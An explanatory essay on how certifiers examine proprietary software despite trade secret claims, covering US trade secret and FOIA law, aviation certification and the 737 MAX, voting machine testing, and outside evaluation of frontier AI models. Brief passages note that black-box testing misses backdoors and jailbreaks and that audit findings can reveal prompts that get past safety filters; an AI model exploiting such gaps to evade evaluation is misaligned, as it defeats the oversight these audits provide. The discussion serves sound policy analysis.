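# Trade secrets and government certification of proprietary software, from voting machines to frontier AI models

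## What a certifier needs to see and what trade secret law protects

Governments certify many products before the public relies on them, and a growing share of those products run on software. The certifying official has to vouch for how a program will behave, but the company that wrote it usually refuses to publish it. Aviation authorities, election offices, criminal courts and defence departments have all faced this conflict, as did Britain over telecoms equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Several governments now face it with the most capable AI models. The value of a certificate depends on who examined what, under which restrictions, what they found, and whether they examined the version in use.

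A certifier is the public body, or the laboratory or person acting for it, that decides whether a product meets a standard. It might ask for a program's source code, the human-readable text that programmers write, or its binary, the machine-readable version that runs on a device. A tool called a compiler turns source code into a binary. For an AI model, a certifier might also ask for the weights, the numbers that training produces and that, with the code that runs them, make up the model. The strongest frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) are closed, meaning that their developers do not release the weights and everyone else uses the models through the developers' services.

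A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), a dispute over pesticide data, the U.S. Supreme Court used an older, broader definition, which covers almost any compilation of information that gives a business an edge over competitors who lack it. Source code and model weights fit easily. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) lists other things an AI company might claim: system prompts, training data, knowledge of what does not work, and even the fact that the company is pursuing a certain capability. Often nobody tests such a claim until it reaches court.

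### Four kinds of access

A certifier can test the product from outside, read the maker's development documents, read the source code under supervision, or hold a copy of the code or weights. Each successive level of access lets the certifier establish more, but also puts the maker's trade secrets at greater risk.

Black-box testing means judging a system only by its outputs for chosen inputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI audits, treats it as the least an auditor should accept, because it yields concrete evidence about the system under audit and requires no theory of how the system works. It may be enough for some questions. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency (NTIA), gives the example of a researcher who wants to know whether a product's decisions discriminate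 unlawfully. But ordinary testing is very bad at ruling out a rare fault.

Suppose a device accepts a nine-digit number and works correctly for every number except 483,920,175. There are a billion possible entries. A laboratory that tries a million of them at random has a chance of 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000, or about 0.001, of hitting the bad one, so it would pass the device about 999 times in a thousand. It would need about 693 million random tests for an even chance of finding the fault. After a million clean results, the laboratory could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about three entries in a million fail, an upper limit three thousand times the true rate.

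If a single nine-digit entry triggers a fault, a laboratory could find it by trying every possible entry. If the fault needs two particular entries in a row, there are 10¹⁸ combinations, and testing them all at a million a second takes more than thirty thousand years. Somebody reading the source code might come across a line that compares the entry with 483,920,175 and then does something odd. The effort of reading depends on the program's length and complexity, and hardly at all on how rare the input is. Readers do miss things, especially when a fault arises from two passages that are far apart and each look harmless. But the rarity of the input gives no protection if somebody planted the fault, since that person knows which number to type.

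The same problem is worse for a language model, because its input can be any text. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that sampling cannot efficiently cover so many possible inputs, so the result depends on which prompting techniques the evaluator tries. They cite Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, for the claim that black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off) and jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards).

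Documents about the development process, such as test plans, incident records and internal evaluation results, let a certifier check whether the maker did the work it claims and where it looked for trouble. Documents also help a certifier interpret test results. An evaluator who has the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to a model, can better judge whether the model failed to answer a dangerous question because it lacked the knowledge or because the developer told it to refuse. The weakness is that the maker writes the documents. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) grades audits on four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, the auditor takes much of what the company supplies on trust. The paper describes the upper two levels, where the auditor has to allow for a company that is trying to deceive, as not yet feasible.

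In supervised reading, the certifier's staff read the source code under the maker's conditions, typically in a room or on a computer that the maker controls, with limits on copying and time. They can follow logic that no test would reach, but often they cannot run their own tools over the whole program or return later with new questions. AI developers can offer something comparable through an interface that lets an evaluator examine a model's internal activity while the weights stay on the company's servers.

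A certifier who has the code can build the program, run any analysis on it and repeat the work without asking anyone. Nobody can find a fault by reading through a model's weights, but an evaluator who has them can compute how a small change to an input would shift the output, and use that to search for failures that a black-box tester could only look for by sampling. Further training on chosen examples can also reveal abilities that the model does not ordinarily show. Charnock and colleagues credit such methods with exposing dangerous capabilities that testing by inputs and outputs misses entirely.

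Writers on AI call the deepest access white-box and intermediate access grey-box, but they define grey-box differently. For Charnock and colleagues, grey-box access gives a partial view of the model's internals. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating AI incidents, uses the term for an investigator who has a deployed system's logs, prompts and tool records but no access to the model itself. In that paper, the typical white-box investigator is the model's owner and the typical black-box investigator is an outside regulator, so the party with the public duty to judge the model tends to start with the least access to it.

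A certifier who reads source code also needs build equivalence, which is proof that the binary in use came from the reviewed code. Without it, the certifier may have read a sound program while the device runs a different one because of a build error, a later update or a deliberate swap.

Evaluations of closed AI models can be too short to be thorough or too long to keep up with changes to the model. Charnock and colleagues note that the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the US company Anthropic, had about a week, and that evaluators with so little time can often identify only obvious weaknesses. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for at least 20 business days for most evaluations. In that time, though, the developer may change the model so much that the version tested is not the one that goes on sale. Brundage and colleagues warn that even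 after release, an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

### Secrets in government hands

The three pieces of American law that matter most here govern what happens to a trade secret after an official sees it, and none of them forbids the official to look.

The Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. § 1905) makes it a crime for federal officers and employees to disclose business secrets they learn through their work "to any extent not authorized by law". Offenders lose their jobs and face a fine, up to a year in prison, or both. The act also covers private-sector workers assigned to an agency and a couple of narrower groups. It does not list state election officials or engineers at private test laboratories, so a vendor who deals with them has to rely on a contract or another law for protection.

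Section 1905 covers only disclosures "not authorized by law", so an official commits no crime under it if another statute authorises the disclosure. The law firm Baker Botts warns AI companies in *When Algorithms Meet Regulators* that a future transparency rule could provide that authority.

Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone may request federal records, including those an agency obtained from a vendor. Exemption 4 lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* traces how the meaning of "confidential" changed. From 1974, the leading test treated information as confidential if its release would make it harder for the government to obtain such information in future or would substantially harm the submitter's competitive position. From 1992, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals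 court in Washington, kept that test only for information that companies had to submit, and protected voluntary submissions whenever the company did not customarily publish them.

The Supreme Court discarded the harm test by a vote of six to three in 2019, in a case about how much food-stamp money individual shops had taken. According to SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, the Court held that information is confidential where its owner customarily and actually treats it as private and provides it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A vendor that guards its source code and gets a promise of secrecy from the certifier meets that standard without proving that a rival would gain from its disclosure.

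The Court did not decide whether the government's assurance is essential. The Department of Justice advises agencies to consider it anyway, and says that information loses its confidential character if the agency told the submitter beforehand that it would publish. Under a 2016 amendment to the Act, agencies may withhold a record only if they foresee harm from its release. According to the Department's *Guide to the Freedom of Information Act*, courts disagree about what counts as harm under Exemption 4. Some look for damage to the submitter's business, which brings back part of the old test, while a federal court in California treated the loss of privacy as sufficient harm.

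Exemption 4 on its own permits an agency to withhold information but does not require it to. The Trade Secrets Act made withholding close to a duty, because the D.C. Circuit had held that the Act, a criminal statute, covers everything the exemption covers. Now that the 2019 ruling has widened the exemption, it is less clear that the two still cover the same information. According to Baker Botts's summary of a 2023 case over Federal Aviation Administration files, the D.C. Circuit held that broad official promises of transparency did not destroy a company's expectation of confidentiality.

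The *Monsanto* case concerns a government that publishes data it receives from companies. To sell a pesticide in the United States, a company must register it with the Environmental Protection Agency and submit test data. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on its data. In 1978 Congress allowed the agency to disclose health and safety data to the public. It also allowed the agency to use one company's data to judge another company's product, after a period of exclusivity and with an offer of payment. Monsanto sued under the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property without just compensation.

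The Supreme Court agreed that a trade secret can be property, and that disclosure destroys it, since the value lies in keeping others out. Whether the government had taken that property turned on what the company could reasonably have expected when it handed the data over, and the answer changed with the date:

| Monsanto submitted the data | What the pesticide law provided | Would disclosure be a taking? |
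|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | No promise either way | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | An express guarantee for data marked as trade secrets | Possibly, unless Monsanto received adequate compensation |
| After 30 September 1978 | Advance notice of use and disclosure | No |

Monsanto relied on the Trade Secrets Act to protect its earliest data, but the Court said the Act does not guarantee confidentiality. Monsanto submitted its latest data knowing the terms, in return for the right to sell, and the Court wrote that this "can hardly be called a taking" as long as the terms are rationally related to a legitimate government interest. The Court did not block the law even for data from the middle years. It held that the trial judge had been wrong to forbid disclosure, because a company in Monsanto's position could sue for compensation.

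Regulators therefore benefit greatly from giving notice beforehand. If a rule allowing inspection, and even some publication, is in force before a company first submits its code, the company will struggle to call it a taking. If the government adopts the same rule after promising secrecy, it may have to pay compensation. There is some risk even when the government has promised nothing. Hattingh cites a 2002 ruling in which a federal appeals court invalidated a state law on publishing cigarette ingredients. No official had promised Philip Morris secrecy, but the court found that the company had a reasonable expectation of it because of how American law had long treated tobacco companies. Hattingh worries that AI laws which exempt trade secrets without limit are now creating the same expectation for AI developers.

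xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to stop a California law that requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets, arguing in part that the law takes its trade secrets. A federal judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026, but *When Courts Become the Regulator*, a commentary by the law firm Jones Walker, stresses that he found only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*.

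### Why vendors want secrecy and why certifiers want to look

Vendors worry first about copying. A rival who obtains the code or the weights gets for free what the maker paid to develop, and no court order can make the rival forget it. xAI called its datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public" in its complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). That argument is strong against handing out source code or weights. It is weaker against publishing a high-level summary, which the Institute for Law and AI observes that Anthropic and OpenAI have done.

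Even a vendor that trusts the inspector completely may fear that someone will steal its secrets from the inspector's laptop. With AI models, even partial access reveals something about the model. Charnock and colleagues describe how an outsider can work out a model's size and architecture from the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word. They also describe how full access to its internal calculations might let someone recover parts of the model, perhaps even weights. An evaluator who works for several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

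Attackers could also use a review's findings. A successful review lists weak points, and the list is most dangerous before the vendor has repaired them. For an AI model, it might include prompts that get past a safety filter or the threshold at which the filter acts.

All of this counts heavily against publication, but less against inspection by someone bound to silence by law or contract. Under the property rule the Supreme Court applied to Monsanto, an owner loses a trade secret by disclosing it to people who owe no duty of confidence, so showing it to an inspector who does owe one leaves the secret intact. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies routinely open sensitive records to financial auditors, prospective buyers and security testers on such terms. An inspector could still break the promise or be robbed. Charnock and colleagues think leaks are unlikely and believe that time-limited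 accounts, on-site reading rooms and access logs can contain the risk. That is a judgement rather than a measurement, and it is easier to accept for a design document than for the complete weights of a frontier model, because a leak of the weights would be permanent.

One argument for inspection is that the vendor has an interest in passing. Without outside access, the company decides which tests to report and under what conditions, and outsiders cannot tell whether it softened or withheld a bad result. Deeper access can also help an honest vendor, since evaluators with more time and context are less likely to report a danger that is not there. Attackers are also not bound by the vendor's access limits, and one commenter told the NTIA that auditors need the means to simulate what a thief could do with a stolen model's architecture and parameters, which black-box testing cannot show.

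Vendors also have reason to claim more secrecy than the law allows, because a doubtful claim carries little risk until someone contests it. Hattingh lists past claims over fracking chemicals, cigarette ingredients and the algorithms American courts use in sentencing, and notes that four state AI transparency bills of 2025 let developers redact whatever they considered a trade secret, with no procedure for contesting the redactions. Federal law on hazardous chemicals is stricter because it can require a firm to justify its claim and lets members of the public petition for a challenge.

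## Aircraft software: certifying the process and delegating the inspection

Aviation authorities have approved software since the early 1980s, usually without taking possession of the source code. The company has to show that it developed the program by a prescribed process. Government engineers inspect samples of the evidence, but they often delegate the inspection to reviewers employed by the company.

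The process comes from DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*. RTCA, an American standards body, completed it in December 2011, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, issues the same text as ED-12C. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) traces the series back to 1982 and describes the current version as an update of a 1992 rewrite. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts the standard as one way, though not the only way, to satisfy its safety regulations. Under the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), a company that chooses this route must follow it in every applicable respect. The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, takes the same position in *AMC 20-115D* (2017).

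### Levels and objectives

How much work a program needs depends on the harm it could do. Engineers separately assess the safety of the aircraft system, determine the worst that could happen if the software malfunctioned, and assign the software a level.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Of which with independence | Code that the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Every condition within every decision |
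| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No requirement |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 | No requirement |

An objective is a result that the company must demonstrate, such as that the source code complies with the design. Independence means that someone other than the author of an item checks it, though the checker can be a colleague from the same company.

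Holloway and Graydon tried to write out the argument that DO-178C leaves implicit. For Level D, the argument has two main claims: the software's requirements correctly refine those of the larger system, and the finished program satisfies the software's requirements. At many steps, they could find no reason stated in the standard or its companion guide why meeting the listed objectives should be enough. The case for the standard therefore rests heavily on aviation's safety record.

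### Tracing requirements and measuring coverage

The company has to record where each part of the program came from. A requirement on the aircraft system leads to high-level software requirements, then to low-level ones detailed enough to program from, and then to source code. Engineers also write the tests from the requirements, because testers who start from the code tend to treat whatever it does as correct and cannot notice a requirement that nobody implemented (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001, *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*).

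Tests written from requirements have the opposite weakness, since they cannot show that the program does nothing beyond those requirements. So the engineers also record which code ran during the tests. If some code never ran, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there. If a line of code made a device mishandle a single nine-digit entry, a coverage report would almost certainly show a branch that had never run, and somebody would have to explain it. This helps catch accidental and leftover code, but an engineer who planted the line deliberately could also write a requirement to justify it, and Level D does not require engineers to measure code coverage.

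Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. A decision is a logical expression that is true or false, and its conditions are the individual true-or-false items within it. The tests must show that each condition can change the decision's outcome on its own. For example, a program might raise the ground spoilers, wing panels that destroy lift after landing, when the wheels are on the ground (A) and either the pilot has pulled a lever (B) or automatic deployment is armed (C). The decision is "A and (B or C)".

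| Test | A: wheels on ground | B: lever pulled | C: automatic armed | Spoilers rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | Yes |
| 2 | False | True | False | No |
| 3 | True | False | False | No |
| 4 | True | False | True | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the outcome changes, so A affects it on its own. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. Three conditions have eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough for MC/DC. A decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ.

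Level B requires only that each decision come out both true and false. Tests 1 and 2 achieve that, but a program whose author had forgotten automatic deployment would still pass them. Test 4 would catch the omission. MC/DC can also miss errors. If the programmer had written "B or C, but not both", all four tests would still give the right answer. The program would fail only when the aircraft was on the ground with the lever pulled and automatic deployment armed. The spoilers would then wrongly stay down, and none of the four tests covers that case. A careful tester working from the requirement might well include it, but MC/DC does not require it.

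Testing every combination of inputs soon becomes impractical. An exercise by Hayhurst and colleagues imagines a decision with 36 inputs and a rig that runs a hundred tests a second. The full set would take about 22 years, while MC/DC could need as few as 37 tests. Decisions that long are rare. Among roughly 20,000 logical expressions in Level A software from five airborne units, about four-fifths had a single condition and two had 36 or more.

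### What leaves the company

The FAA asks a company to submit only the documents listed in one section of DO-178C. The Plan for Software Aspects of Certification describes the system, its proposed level and how the company intends to meet the objectives. The Software Configuration Index lists the exact files and versions in the product. The Software Accomplishment Summary reports what the company did, including any unresolved problems. The company keeps the requirements, source code and test records, and should produce them on request. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, says companies sometimes submit their verification results but nobody expects them to submit the test procedures.

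For software at every level above D, the source code is part of the type design, the approved definition of the product, so the FAA approves code that it does not normally hold.

The agency's engineers, or people acting for them, can go and inspect a company's software and records. The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2003) set out four reviews, called stages of involvement. The planning review covers the company's plans and standards. The development review takes place once at least half of the requirements, design and code are complete, and gives reviewers access to the source code. The verification review takes place once at least half of the testing data exist. The last review follows the final build, when all the records should be ready. In April 2017 the agency deleted part of the chapter on these reviews to allow more flexibility, according to *Software Approval Guidelines* (2017).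 The number of reviews is now a matter of judgement and can be zero.

Reviewers work mainly by sampling, for example by following one system requirement through the code to a test result. The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018) include optional scoresheets for deciding how closely to look. These award points for a company's certification experience, its openness and the abilities of its delegated reviewers. A company with a high score can expect less scrutiny of its next product, with medium FAA involvement even for Level A software and low involvement for Level C.

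The law also lets the FAA delegate inspection to qualified private people. A Designated Engineering Representative may be an employee of the manufacturer or an outside consultant. A large manufacturer can hold an Organization Designation Authorization, under which a unit inside the company makes findings on the FAA's behalf. Delegation solves much of the trade secret problem, because employees can review source code without disclosing it outside the company. It also gives a small agency access to expertise it could not hire. The drawback is that the company under review pays the reviewer.

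The FAA deals with build equivalence by supervising the build. Before an official test, an inspector checks that the company took the right files from its controlled library, followed the approved build instructions and loaded the right version. For software installed on an aircraft, the inspector can watch the loading or accept the manufacturer's records of it. These checks are good at catching mix-ups but weaker against a deliberate swap. The guidelines' example of an integrity check, a cyclic redundancy check, detects accidental corruption, but someone who can alter the file can also make the altered version produce the same check value.

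### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward, which changed how it handled. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down without a command from the pilots. A falsely high reading from a single sensor could trigger it repeatedly.

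Boeing wanted the FAA to agree that pilots of the older model needed only a few hours of training on a computer or tablet. It told the agency that MCAS could activate only in a high-speed, wind-up turn, a manoeuvre outside normal flight. That stopped being true when Boeing extended the system to low speeds. Boeing also increased how far MCAS could move the tail surface at a time, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. In an agreement with prosecutors, quoted in the D.C. Circuit's *Flyers Rights Education Fund v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2023), Boeing later admitted that one of its employees had realised that MCAS was "running rampant" at ordinary speeds and had written that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Boeing did not correct the record. It reminded the FAA that the agency had agreed to leave MCAS out of its report on pilot training, and the pilots' manuals did not mention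 it. In 2022 a jury acquitted the former Boeing pilot whom prosecutors had charged with fraud over the affair.

After the crashes, the FAA asked a Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR) to examine how it had certified the flight controls. The team had an independent chairman and 28 members from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, and it spent two weeks on compliance records that Boeing held. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) reports that the FAA had delegated a high percentage of the approvals to Boeing's unit and knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently. Boeing had not consistently updated its safety documents as the design changed, and the documents it submitted never evaluated MCAS as one complete function. The FAA office responsible was short of experienced engineers. The team also heard of undue pressure on Boeing's delegated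 reviewers. It did not object to delegation itself, provided the authority stays properly engaged.

The Democratic majority's staff on the House transportation committee went further in September 2020, finding that a Boeing test pilot in 2012 had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended MCAS activation in a simulator and had considered the result catastrophic. Several of Boeing's delegated reviewers knew of the test, and the staff found no evidence that any of them had told the FAA. Of the delegated reviewers who responded to a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent reported undue pressure. The staff's report is partisan, but these findings rest on Boeing's own records, and the complaint about pressure matches what the international team had heard.

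Neither set of findings depends on a coding error. MCAS did what its requirements called for, using a false reading. A reviewer who traced those requirements through the code and tests could have found everything in order. Holloway and Graydon point out that DO-178C relies on a separate safety process and on sound system requirements. The MAX's problems arose in those areas. Indonesian accident investigators found that Boeing had rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic. JATR concluded more broadly that complying with every applicable rule does not necessarily make a complex system safe.

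Handing over the source code probably would not have helped much. The FAA lacked an accurate page or two explaining when MCAS could activate, how far it could move the tail and how many sensors it used. Boeing did not need trade secret law to keep that information from the agency, because Boeing's own employees did so much of the checking.

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers of large airliners must now tell the FAA about any system that can act on critical flight controls without a pilot's command, including how it can fail. They face penalties for knowingly withholding this information. The FAA must approve each member of a manufacturer's delegated unit, and the law forbids supervisors to interfere with their work. It also restricts delegation for novel features and extends whistleblower protection to manufacturers'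 employees.

The act kept delegation in place. In 2024 an expert panel created by the act concluded that Boeing had reorganised its unit, reducing opportunities for interference, but that managers could still retaliate against reviewers through pay and layoff rankings.

### The documents behind the return to service

The FAA grounded the MAX for twenty months. Its *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) records that an independent panel of safety, systems and flight-test specialists evaluated the redesign, in addition to the agency's own staff. The FAA let the aircraft fly again in November 2020. Flyers Rights Education Fund, a passengers' group, had used the Freedom of Information Act to request the documents the agency relied on. The FAA found more than a hundred, released some, and withheld or redacted most under Exemption 4.

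The D.C. Circuit upheld the FAA's decision to withhold the disputed papers in June 2023. The passengers' group had cited the agency's public promises of transparency and a statement by Boeing's chief executive that the company would have "the most open book the world has ever seen". The judges found no explicit commitment in these remarks to release the papers. FAA policy also forbade releasing an applicant's proprietary data without written permission.

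The court accepted the group's argument that the government's own analysis can sometimes be published without revealing what a company supplied. But it found that the FAA's comments on Boeing's submissions would have revealed Boeing's technical data and its methods of showing compliance, so the exemption covered those too. The group also argued that the methods Boeing used to satisfy safety rules were a kind of secret law. The judges disagreed, since Boeing had developed the methods for the MAX and no regulation required the FAA to accept them for any other aircraft. On whether the harmless parts could be released, a Boeing paralegal had declared that even the tables of contents offered a "roadmap" to how the company obtains certification.

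The ruling concerns what the statute permits, and the court had no reason to assess whether the redesigned aircraft was safe. In practice, the ruling left people outside the process, including six aviation safety experts who had supported the passengers' group in court, unable to check the reasoning behind the FAA's decision.

Regulators can still avoid this outcome by stating explicitly beforehand that they will publish the information, since the FAA did not dispute that such notice defeats a claim of confidentiality. But notice has no effect on records that never reach the agency. The Supreme Court held in *Forsham v. Harris* (1980) that records an agency has a right to obtain but has not obtained are not agency records under the Freedom of Information Act. Most DO-178C evidence falls into that category.

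### Machine learning

Tracing code to requirements works because programmers write the code to satisfy written requirements. A neural network that recognises runways in camera images also runs on code, but that code mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and the network's behaviour comes from weights set during training. Engineers cannot match an individual weight to a requirement. Code coverage is no more informative, because the program that runs the network may contain so few decisions that a single image exercises nearly every line. Testing with that image would show almost nothing about how the network will handle fog or unfamiliar runway markings.

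DO-178C calls numbers kept separate from the code "parameter data items" and requires the company to show that a file of them is correct and complete. An engineer can do that for a table of engine limits by comparing each entry with its specification. A file of network weights has no such specification, and the closest thing to a written requirement for "recognise a runway" is the set of images the developer chose for training.

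Certifiers therefore have to look at different evidence. Under EASA's approach, called learning assurance, the developer defines the conditions in which the system is supposed to work, shows that its data represent them, tests the model on data held back from training, and verifies the model again after converting it to run on the aircraft's hardware. The last step matters for build equivalence because conversion can change a network's outputs. This evidence also exposes more of what a company may want to keep secret, since reviewers who once sampled requirements and code would need to sample the training data.

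In 2019, the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE began work on a standard to fill the gap, numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. It was still a draft in 2025. The committee planned to limit the first edition to models that the developer trains and freezes before they enter service, so that the version in flight would be the one the authority had approved. A 2024 FAA roadmap also distinguishes frozen systems from those that keep learning in service.

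EASA published its first proposed rules for AI in November 2025 and took comments until February 2026. The rules are meant to bring aviation into line with the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. They cover machine learning that assists people or works alongside them, but not more autonomous systems, which EASA left for later. EASA planned a second proposal to apply the general requirements to particular parts of aviation.

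## Voting machines: accredited laboratories, state reviews and published code

Aircraft makers largely inspect their own software on the government's behalf. American voting machine makers that want federal certification must instead show their source code to an outside laboratory, though they choose the laboratory from a short approved list and pay for its work.

### Federal certification

In the Help America Vote Act of 2002, Congress created the Election Assistance Commission (EAC) and told it to set standards for voting systems, called the Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG), and have accredited laboratories test against them. Federal law does not require vendors to take part or states to insist that they do, but many states accept only equipment that is federally certified or has at least been tested to federal standards, according to Votebeat's *Can VotingWorks’ publicly viewable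 software code help restore faith in voting machines?* (2025).

The U.S. Election Assistance Commission (EAC) sets out its certification procedure in the *Voting System Testing and Certification Program Manual Version 3.0*. The National Institute of Standards and Technology evaluates a laboratory's competence, and the EAC then accredits it. The EAC approves the laboratory's test plan, the laboratory tests the system and reads the source code, and the EAC reviews the laboratory's report before deciding whether to certify the system. The EAC mostly judges documents. For example, when it approved a report on a system from the nonprofit vendor VotingWorks in August 2026, it relied on the test plan, the test cases, the resulting records and the report itself, according to its *Approval of VotingWorks VxSuite 4.0 Test Report* (2026).

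The laboratory reads the code to check for conformity. For VotingWorks, SLI Compliance compared the code with the guidelines and the vendor's own coding standards. *VotingWorks VxSuite 4.0 Voting System Test Report version 3.0* (Bickley, 2026) records that SLI found the code modular and readable, with enough error handling. Code with these qualities can still have security flaws that let a poll worker with a screwdriver change the totals. SLI also ran security tests. It read the code of ready-made components, such as the operating system, only where somebody had modified them.

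Voting machine certification handles build equivalence better than aviation does, at least on paper. Before the EAC issues a certificate, the vendor has to document a "trusted build". The laboratory wipes a computer, installs the compiler and other tools, loads the source code that its reviewers read, and compiles the binary there. At each stage it records file signatures (hashes), short values computed from a file's contents that change if even one character of the file changes. A copy of the software goes into a repository, and the vendor supplies tools for checking machines in the field against the certified version.

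A signature of this kind resists deliberate tampering, unlike the cyclic redundancy check in the FAA's guidelines, but only while its algorithm remains secure. The EAC's *Testing & Certification Program Manual, Version 2.0* (2015) named SHA-1 as the programme's main algorithm, and two years later researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 signature. Malicious software on a voting machine can also return the correct signature when an official queries it, so the official has to read the machine's storage with separate equipment.

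State and local officials do most of that checking. The 2015 manual made them responsible for confirming that delivered machines match the certified ones and for testing before each election. The EAC can visit factories and review machines in the field, and vendors must report malfunctions within 15 business days. According to *The real election tech vulnerabilities in 2026* (Gibson, 2026), no central database tracks which jurisdictions have installed which software updates.

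Under the manual, the EAC releases whatever vendors submit unless a law protects it, and vendors must use the least restrictive markings possible. In its rules for laboratories, the EAC made the manufacturer, not the laboratory, responsible for identifying proprietary material. In practice the public gets the conclusions but seldom the evidence. SLI's report on VotingWorks lists a record of the trusted build and a list of hashes as unrestricted attachments, but marks the test cases and the detailed results of the source code review as proprietary. Anyone can download VotingWorks' source code, but the laboratory's account of how it examined that code is confidential.

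### California and Ohio look again

In 2007 two states hired their own experts to examine machines that laboratories had already passed under a federal scheme run by the National Association of State Election Directors. The EAC's programme replaced that scheme in January. There was already reason to doubt the old scheme. In 2006 the EAC had declined to give interim accreditation to Ciber, the laboratory that had tested much of the country's voting software, because Ciber could not document that it had carried out all the required tests.

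California's Secretary of State, Debra Bowen, commissioned the University of California to conduct a "Top-to-Bottom Review" of voting machines from three vendors, Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia. Matt Bishop of UC Davis and David Wagner of UC Berkeley led the study, which took less than two months. For each vendor, one team read the source code, another read the documentation, and a "red team" attacked the equipment as an adversary would. A separate team tested whether disabled voters could use the machines. The reviewers signed confidentiality agreements and put details that might help an attacker in private annexes for the state.

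The red teams got past the security of all three systems. The source code reviewers found that an attacker who tampered with a single Diebold machine or its memory card could plant a virus that would spread to the county's central computer and from there to every other machine. They found comparable routes in the Hart and Sequoia systems. Diebold had also not fixed flaws that earlier researchers had published. The reviewers concluded that the security of an election run on Diebold's equipment depended almost entirely on how well officials guarded that equipment.

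Vendors and many county officials objected that the red teams had worked without the locks, seals and supervision of a real election. This was a fair point about how likely an attack was, but it did not explain why laboratories had passed software that a handful of academics could break in a few weeks. The most likely explanation is that the laboratories had checked the software against a list of requirements, while Bowen's teams, which had no vendor as a client, tried to make it fail.

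Bowen withdrew approval from all three systems in August 2007 and restored it with conditions. Counties could use no more than one Diebold or Sequoia touchscreen machine in each polling place on election day, mainly for disabled voters, and had to count all of its votes by hand from the paper record. They could use Hart machines more widely, under tighter security rules. A fourth vendor, ES&S, lost approval for a system used in Los Angeles because it had not submitted it in time for review, and later regained approval with conditions. Bowen used a power that the federal programme lacks. A state can refuse to let vendors sell their systems there unless they open the code to reviewers it has chosen.

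Ohio's EVEREST study followed in December 2007. Academic teams examined source code and equipment from ES&S, Hart and Premier, Diebold's renamed election business. They found critical security failures in all three systems, including some that California had already reported.

### Candidates and voters who want to see the code

Outsiders with a grievance have found it harder than state governments to get voting machines examined. In November 2006 Vern Buchanan beat Christine Jennings for a seat in Congress from Florida by 369 votes. In Sarasota County, about 18,000 voters who used ES&S's touchscreen machines, roughly one in seven, recorded no choice in that race, compared with about one in forty of those who voted by post on paper. The machines kept no paper record, so a recount could only repeat the electronic totals.

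Jennings sued and asked for the source code. A state judge refused in December 2006 because he considered her experts' suspicions conjecture and thought granting access would gut the law's protection of trade secrets. An appeals court declined to intervene. Jennings needed the code to find the evidence of a fault that the court required before granting access, a problem familiar from other trade secret disputes.

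Other people did see the source code. Florida hired a group of computer scientists, including Bishop and Wagner, who found security weaknesses but no error that would explain the missing votes. Congress then asked its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, to investigate. The agency confirmed that the source code held by the state compiled into the certified binary, and found that binary on all 115 machines it sampled. In February 2008 it reported that the tests had greatly reduced the chance that the machines were to blame, but had not ruled it out. Many researchers blame the screen layout, which made the race easy to overlook. On that evidence, the judge's refusal probably did not change who held the seat. But the losing candidate, who believed the state's own equipment had spoiled the contest, had to accept the word of experts picked by the state and Congress.

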